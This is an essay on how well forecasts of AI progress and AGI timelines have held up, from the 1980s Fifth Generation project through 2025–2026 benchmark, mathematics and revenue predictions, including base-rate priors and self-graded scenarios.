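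Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It ran for ten years and cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The engineers combined parallel processors with logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced technology the country's computer industry wanted.

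Two computer scientists judged the project more favorably that month. Shapiro (1992) concluded that it had reached its technological goals and shown that logic programming was practical, though not that it was superior. He thought the engineers should have let people who needed the applications develop them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets, but he said its economic impact so far was close to zero.

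The Fifth Generation project is therefore a poor example of a failed AGI forecast. Its machines for logical inference worked, but inference turned out not to be the component that mattered, because it is little use without knowledge to apply it to, and people had to write that knowledge down by hand. Today's leading models acquired their knowledge by training on text.

### Ninety-five predictions

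Three anecdotes are too few to show how accurate forecasters usually are. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had put together by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it.

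The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. A cynical explanation is that a date in this range is close enough to attract interest and funding, but far enough away that the predictor will have retired. The mathematician I. J. Good twice chose dates in this range. In 1962 he guessed 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

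Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check were within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, relied on a comparison in which they later agreed they had made a mistake. They reported that 34 percent of expert predictions (21 of 62) and 39 percent of non-expert predictions (13 of 33) were 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups.

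Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, using a wider window:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, with AGI researchers and futurists making most of the predictions in the cluster. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found the same order in predictions made since 2000. The median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Each group had only 6 to 16 statements.

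The correction doesn't show that experts are more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it and to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes pooled predictions too early by an amount on the order of decades. The collection's contents also depend on who looked for forecasts. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

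The earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) reports that the six earliest predictions all gave dates less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years was the median for the collection. If each had an even chance of being below the median, all six would be below it only 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶).

### The 2016 milestones, ten years on

In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones as well as HLMI, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. In June 2023, Alexander graded these predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, by comparing the median predicted year for each milestone with the year AI reached it. He admitted that deciding when AI had reached a milestone was often subjective.

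By his count, the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, and simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, which was five years too late. Of the milestones they had been 90 percent sure AI would reach by then, it missed only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

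Twenty-one milestones were still open in 2023. Some now have a fairly clear answer:

| Milestone | 2016 median | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | Met, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution shows |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Almost certainly met, since AI reached gold-medal standard in the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 |
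| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Almost certainly met |
| Play an unfamiliar game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | Close, judging by recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, though that test has no ten-minute limit |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | Probably open, since robots still fail at most household tasks |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Probably open, for the same reason |

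The update changes Alexander's verdict that the researchers had no consistent bias. In 2023 he couldn't count the two mathematics forecasts as errors, because their dates were decades away. The first was 40 years too late and the second about 26, while the forecasts he had graded as too late missed by five years at most. The researchers were too pessimistic about the hardest intellectual work and, to a lesser extent, too optimistic about robots.

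Even the respondents' good results may be partly luck. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, six years after the first survey, the typical predicted date had moved three years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six or seven years for a moderately hard task, whatever year it is. They will look prescient if the task happens to be that far away. The two mathematics dates were an exception, since respondents had moved them 29 and 24 years earlier by 2022.

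### Forecasting from failure alone

A forecaster who distrusts all these opinions could use only the fact that people have long tried to build AGI and haven't succeeded. The usual starting point is the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of that chance, from 0 to 100 percent, is equally likely. After N failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (N + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next k years gives:

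chance of AGI within k years = 1 − (N + 1) ÷ (N + k + 1)

No one has built AGI in the 70 years since 1956. Based on that record alone, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 − 71/80, or about 11 percent, that someone will build it in the nine years from 2027 to 2035. The cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 percent until 2097.

Laplace's rule gives absurdly high probabilities for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the scientists at Dartmouth, using this rule, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If each day counted as a trial instead, the chance for the first year would have been 99.7 percent. After 70 years the length of a trial hardly matters, since daily trials still give about 11 percent for 2027 to 2035, but the result still depends on the high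 probabilities assigned at the start.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, replaces it with a more sensible starting point. He asks how likely success was in the first year of research, and answers by looking at how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures took. If that first chance was 1 in X, his preferred version of the rule gives:

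chance of AGI within k years = 1 − (X + N − 1) ÷ (X + N + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which X is 2. Davidson favours values between 100 and 1,000.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |

Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because a year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much weaker computers than a year does now. Davidson therefore also counted each 1 percent increase in total research effort, or in the computing used for the largest AI system, as a trial. That computing has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, so one year now counts as about 160 trials. As of 2021, his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with research effort and 15 percent with computing. His overall estimate,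 which allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8 percent, and he thought anything from 1 to 18 percent was reasonable.

Neither method uses any evidence about how close AI has come. A year in which funding collapsed and the year GPT-4 came out both count as failures to produce AGI. Davidson's version partly takes account of the extra computing, but not of what it achieved. According to Epoch AI, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the AI of the time was far less capable than an AGI. Now that AI is more capable, the omission could make them too low.

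Davidson leaves out that evidence deliberately, because he wants a starting point, or prior, that people can agree on before they argue about what the latest models mean. Forecasters can then use the prior to work out how strong the other evidence must be to support a given forecast. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus forecast implied about a 72 percent chance of a general AI before 2036. To reach that figure from Laplace's 11 percent, a forecaster would need evidence about 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Starting from 2.4 percent, the evidence would have to be about 105 times as likely. A person who finds recent progress less convincing than that should give a lower figure than Metaculus.

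### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

The first half of this argument is exaggerated. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32 percent within 50. The 42 percent who expected it to take more than 50 years were right. Muehlhauser adds that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. Even during the 1980s boom, when companies were buying programs that imitated specialists, senior researchers warned against inflated hopes. They coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the boom's peak.

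The record also looks bad partly because, until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can fail. Suppose one researcher predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2010, another predicted 2070, and it arrives in 2040. Both are wrong by 30 years, but in 2026 a critic can count only the first as a failure. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were therefore too early. The 2016 mathematics forecasts could also fail by being too late, because AI has reached those milestones. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

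Past failure to build AGI is weak evidence against building it soon, even when counted properly. If AGI had a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, then by Davidson's rule 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. He concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must either have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have other evidence.

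The early forecasters' reasoning is a better guide than their record. They saw one component working and underestimated how hard the others would be. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish problems that can be solved with enough work and money from problems that need a new idea, and argue that people can forecast only the first kind well. Forecasts based on computing power assume that AGI is the first kind. That assumption was wrong in the 1960s, and it could be wrong again if lasting memory or judgment needs an idea nobody has had. But the gaps that made Simon's and Minsky's predictions fail were largely in language, common sense and pattern recognition, where AI has since improved greatly.

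The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this kind of objection in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser read it 50 years later and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus examined the methods researchers were using and explained what they couldn't do, without a long record of failed predictions to point to. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, so his objections don't automatically apply to models that learn from data.

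## How forecasts made since 2020 have scored

Recent forecasts are easier to score than Simon's, whose meaning critics still dispute, because many forecasters answer questions with written resolution criteria and deadlines a year or two away. Dozens of these questions have reached their deadlines. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, were off by decades in mathematics, and were about right that the wider economy would change little at first.

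### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants revised their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). On long-run questions, the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Participants could not update their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

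The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's performance on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
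| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some teams that expected slow progress had argued that their colleagues were paying too much attention to the last few years and too little to the longer run.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. That probably helps explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

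Earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the first year's scores were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Open Philanthropy found that users in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The 2022 tournament's AGI forecasts can't be scored yet. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. AI experts gave 9 percent, but only five of them answered. Participants also forecast when an "advanced AI" would be announced, using criteria much like Barnett's but with the game Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 percent range of 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with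 a range starting in 2029. An announcement between 2029 and 2035 would therefore be a serious miss for the superforecasters but fall within the experts' range.

The superforecasters probably didn't have firm views about AGI. In a follow-up survey, about 38 percent of them agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 26 percent gave it at least a 50 percent chance of arising by 2070.

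### One year ahead

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey that looked much less far ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of the survey on X or through the AI Digest's newsletter. The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers, since half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

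| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
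| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast of 40 percent for the end of 2025 looks almost perfect, but many of the respondents had already seen the result of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with a reported score of 24 percent. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was below 24 percent, so AI had beaten it before 2025 began.

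Revenue was the biggest surprise, at almost twice the forecast. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only part of the miss. The companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average squared error is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3, or 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The weapons result is debatable because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to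 call that answer ambiguous. Without that question, the error falls to 0.141.

### Levels for 2030 that arrived in 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panellists were less accurate in their short-run forecasts. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed.

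That is five years early, but it means solving five of 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, though not all the same one. Together they had solved three, or 20 percent, so a forecaster who looked at their combined results would have been less surprised.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published forecasts that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule.

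He thinks one of his mistakes was treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step. If a score keeps doubling, 2 percent becomes 32 percent after four steps, while adding two points each time gives only 10 percent. A score can't double past 100 percent, so near the top it makes more sense to multiply the odds of solving a problem. On FrontierMath, the odds rose from 1:49 (2 percent) in late 2024 to 2:3 (40 percent) at the end of 2025, a factor of about 33. If they had kept growing at that rate, AI would have reached about 90 percent by September 2026, compared with 69 percent if the score had risen in a straight line.

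The result of this method also depends on the starting point. Measured from o3's 24 percent, the odds only about doubled during 2025, and the same calculation gives 54 percent for September 2026. A forecaster had to decide whether o3 was the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump. Todd says he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

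In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would be at the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The public's median was already too low, and the result was less than half an hour below the other two medians with more than seven months left in the year. Todd's forecast of 6 hours looked on track in October.

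AI may also have caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. LEAP's groups expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, between 2028 and 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically level with them. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disagrees. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters still led the overall table, and that most questions settled so far were short-run ones with plenty of data, which suit AI. LEAP's dates haven't clearly failed, because they were for AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

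### Twenty-eight years early in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, but an OpenAI model solved one in September 2026.

Other forecasters expected it sooner, but few expected it this soon. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had thought AI might be much better at difficult problems with known answers than at finding new ideas.

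In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, based on only 17 people's answers. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so some of the expected delay was for review and publication.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, according to Todd. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

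The solution to a Millennium problem came from an unreleased model, and it would have been hard to predict from public evidence even a few weeks ahead. In July 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved another century-old problem. But in August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still said the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI's Astra had failed to solve them, although OpenAI researcher Noam Brown believed that more computing power could change that.

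### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes enough numerical predictions to check as events unfold. Lifland and Kokotajlo measure the pace of events against these predictions, where 100 percent means events are on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

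| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, for Anthropic |

In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, weighting each category of prediction equally. The mean across individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. For time horizons, the result depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. METR's measurements moved at 66 percent of the pace of the curve in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. The measurements moved at 104 percent of the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario.

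In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise may come from leaving out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. They acknowledged that parts of the scenario for mid-2026 were wrong, such as the prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects, and that their biggest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI.

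*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, was more favourable. It found events about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The scenario was then six months old, so a one-month delay means events were moving at about 83 percent of the predicted pace.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up AI research much less than the scenario had predicted. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably didn't improve that much in three months. More likely, their August estimate was too low or METR's is too high.

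These authors graded their own forecast, which leaves room for generous choices, but they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and many of their errors. The *State of AI Report*, another annual forecast, also grades its own predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. Lee points out that nobody can apply this rule to "AGI 2027" because the report doesn't define it.

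### Company leaders and the economy

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, counts this as a miss. According to an Anthropic securities filing, AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code at his own company in September 2026, a year after the latest date he had predicted.

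By early September 2026, the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Four were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, made in a bet, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

Another judge would probably have graded Altman's prediction differently. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate. They cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. They and the judge of Altman's prediction were looking at much the same events, and neither prediction gave a number that could determine whether it had come true.

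In October 2026, Todd compared the groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That is consistent with the website's poor grades, since a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as wrong.

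Multiplying Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 by a delay factor of one to three would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But Todd derived his rule from predictions about the next few months, most of them about narrower abilities, so there is no particular reason to expect the same factor over several years.

Todd has reasons to favour this ranking. In March 2025 he argued in an 80,000 Hours article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Finding that the companies were nearly right helps him answer them. He also chose which forecasts to compare, and many were about tests on which AI had improved quickly. But he gives his own numbers and reports misses that make him look bad. The tournament results and LEAP's published medians, which don't depend on his choices, also support his main conclusion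 that most people underestimated AI's progress on tests. His judgment of company leaders is harder to check, because he doesn't score a complete list of their predictions.

Economic forecasts have had mixed results. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

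### From test scores to AGI dates

There is almost no evidence yet on whether the people who forecast these results best also give better dates for AGI. The only AGI forecasts whose dates have passed are very early ones, such as Musk's, and all of those were wrong. The median dates from the large surveys and panels are still in the future.

The first serious test could be the 2022 question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which comes due in 2030. The AI experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does. If he doesn't, it would barely change the argument, because it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

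The benchmark results also provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give a 0.2 percent chance of all four from the experts' forecasts and a 0.003 percent chance from the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But the four are closely related, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them. If all four measured the same surprise, they would favour the experts by only between two to one and four to one, the range for the individual questions. The actual ratio is somewhere between these extremes, and probably nearer the lower end. Epoch AI notes a similar overlap among the benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey.

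Epoch AI also compared respondents in that survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks.

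One reason for this is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real jobs, and higher scores would then give them little reason to change their forecast.

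The economic evidence partly supports that view. At the end of 2025, AI could solve 40 percent of FrontierMath's problems but assisted with only 5.7 percent of work. RE-Bench's research tasks give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, unlike research at an AI company, where the code can run to millions of lines. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models have become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expected AGI early, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expected it late. The main evidence against this is revenue, which grew faster than either group expected. Mathematics is another exception, because success on FrontierMath carried over to previously unsolved problems.

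A forecaster who was badly wrong about one ability should move her AGI date only as far as that ability was delaying it. Suppose that in 2024 she expected AI to have lasting memory in 2042, to do original mathematics in 2045, and to have every other ability AGI needs before then, so her AGI date was 2045. When AI did original mathematics in 2026, her mathematics forecast was wrong by 19 years, but her AGI date should move only three years, to 2042, unless the result also makes her expect memory sooner. It probably should, because both abilities depend partly on the same growth in computing and the same researchers. How much sooner is a matter of judgment, and none of the questions graded so far can settle it.
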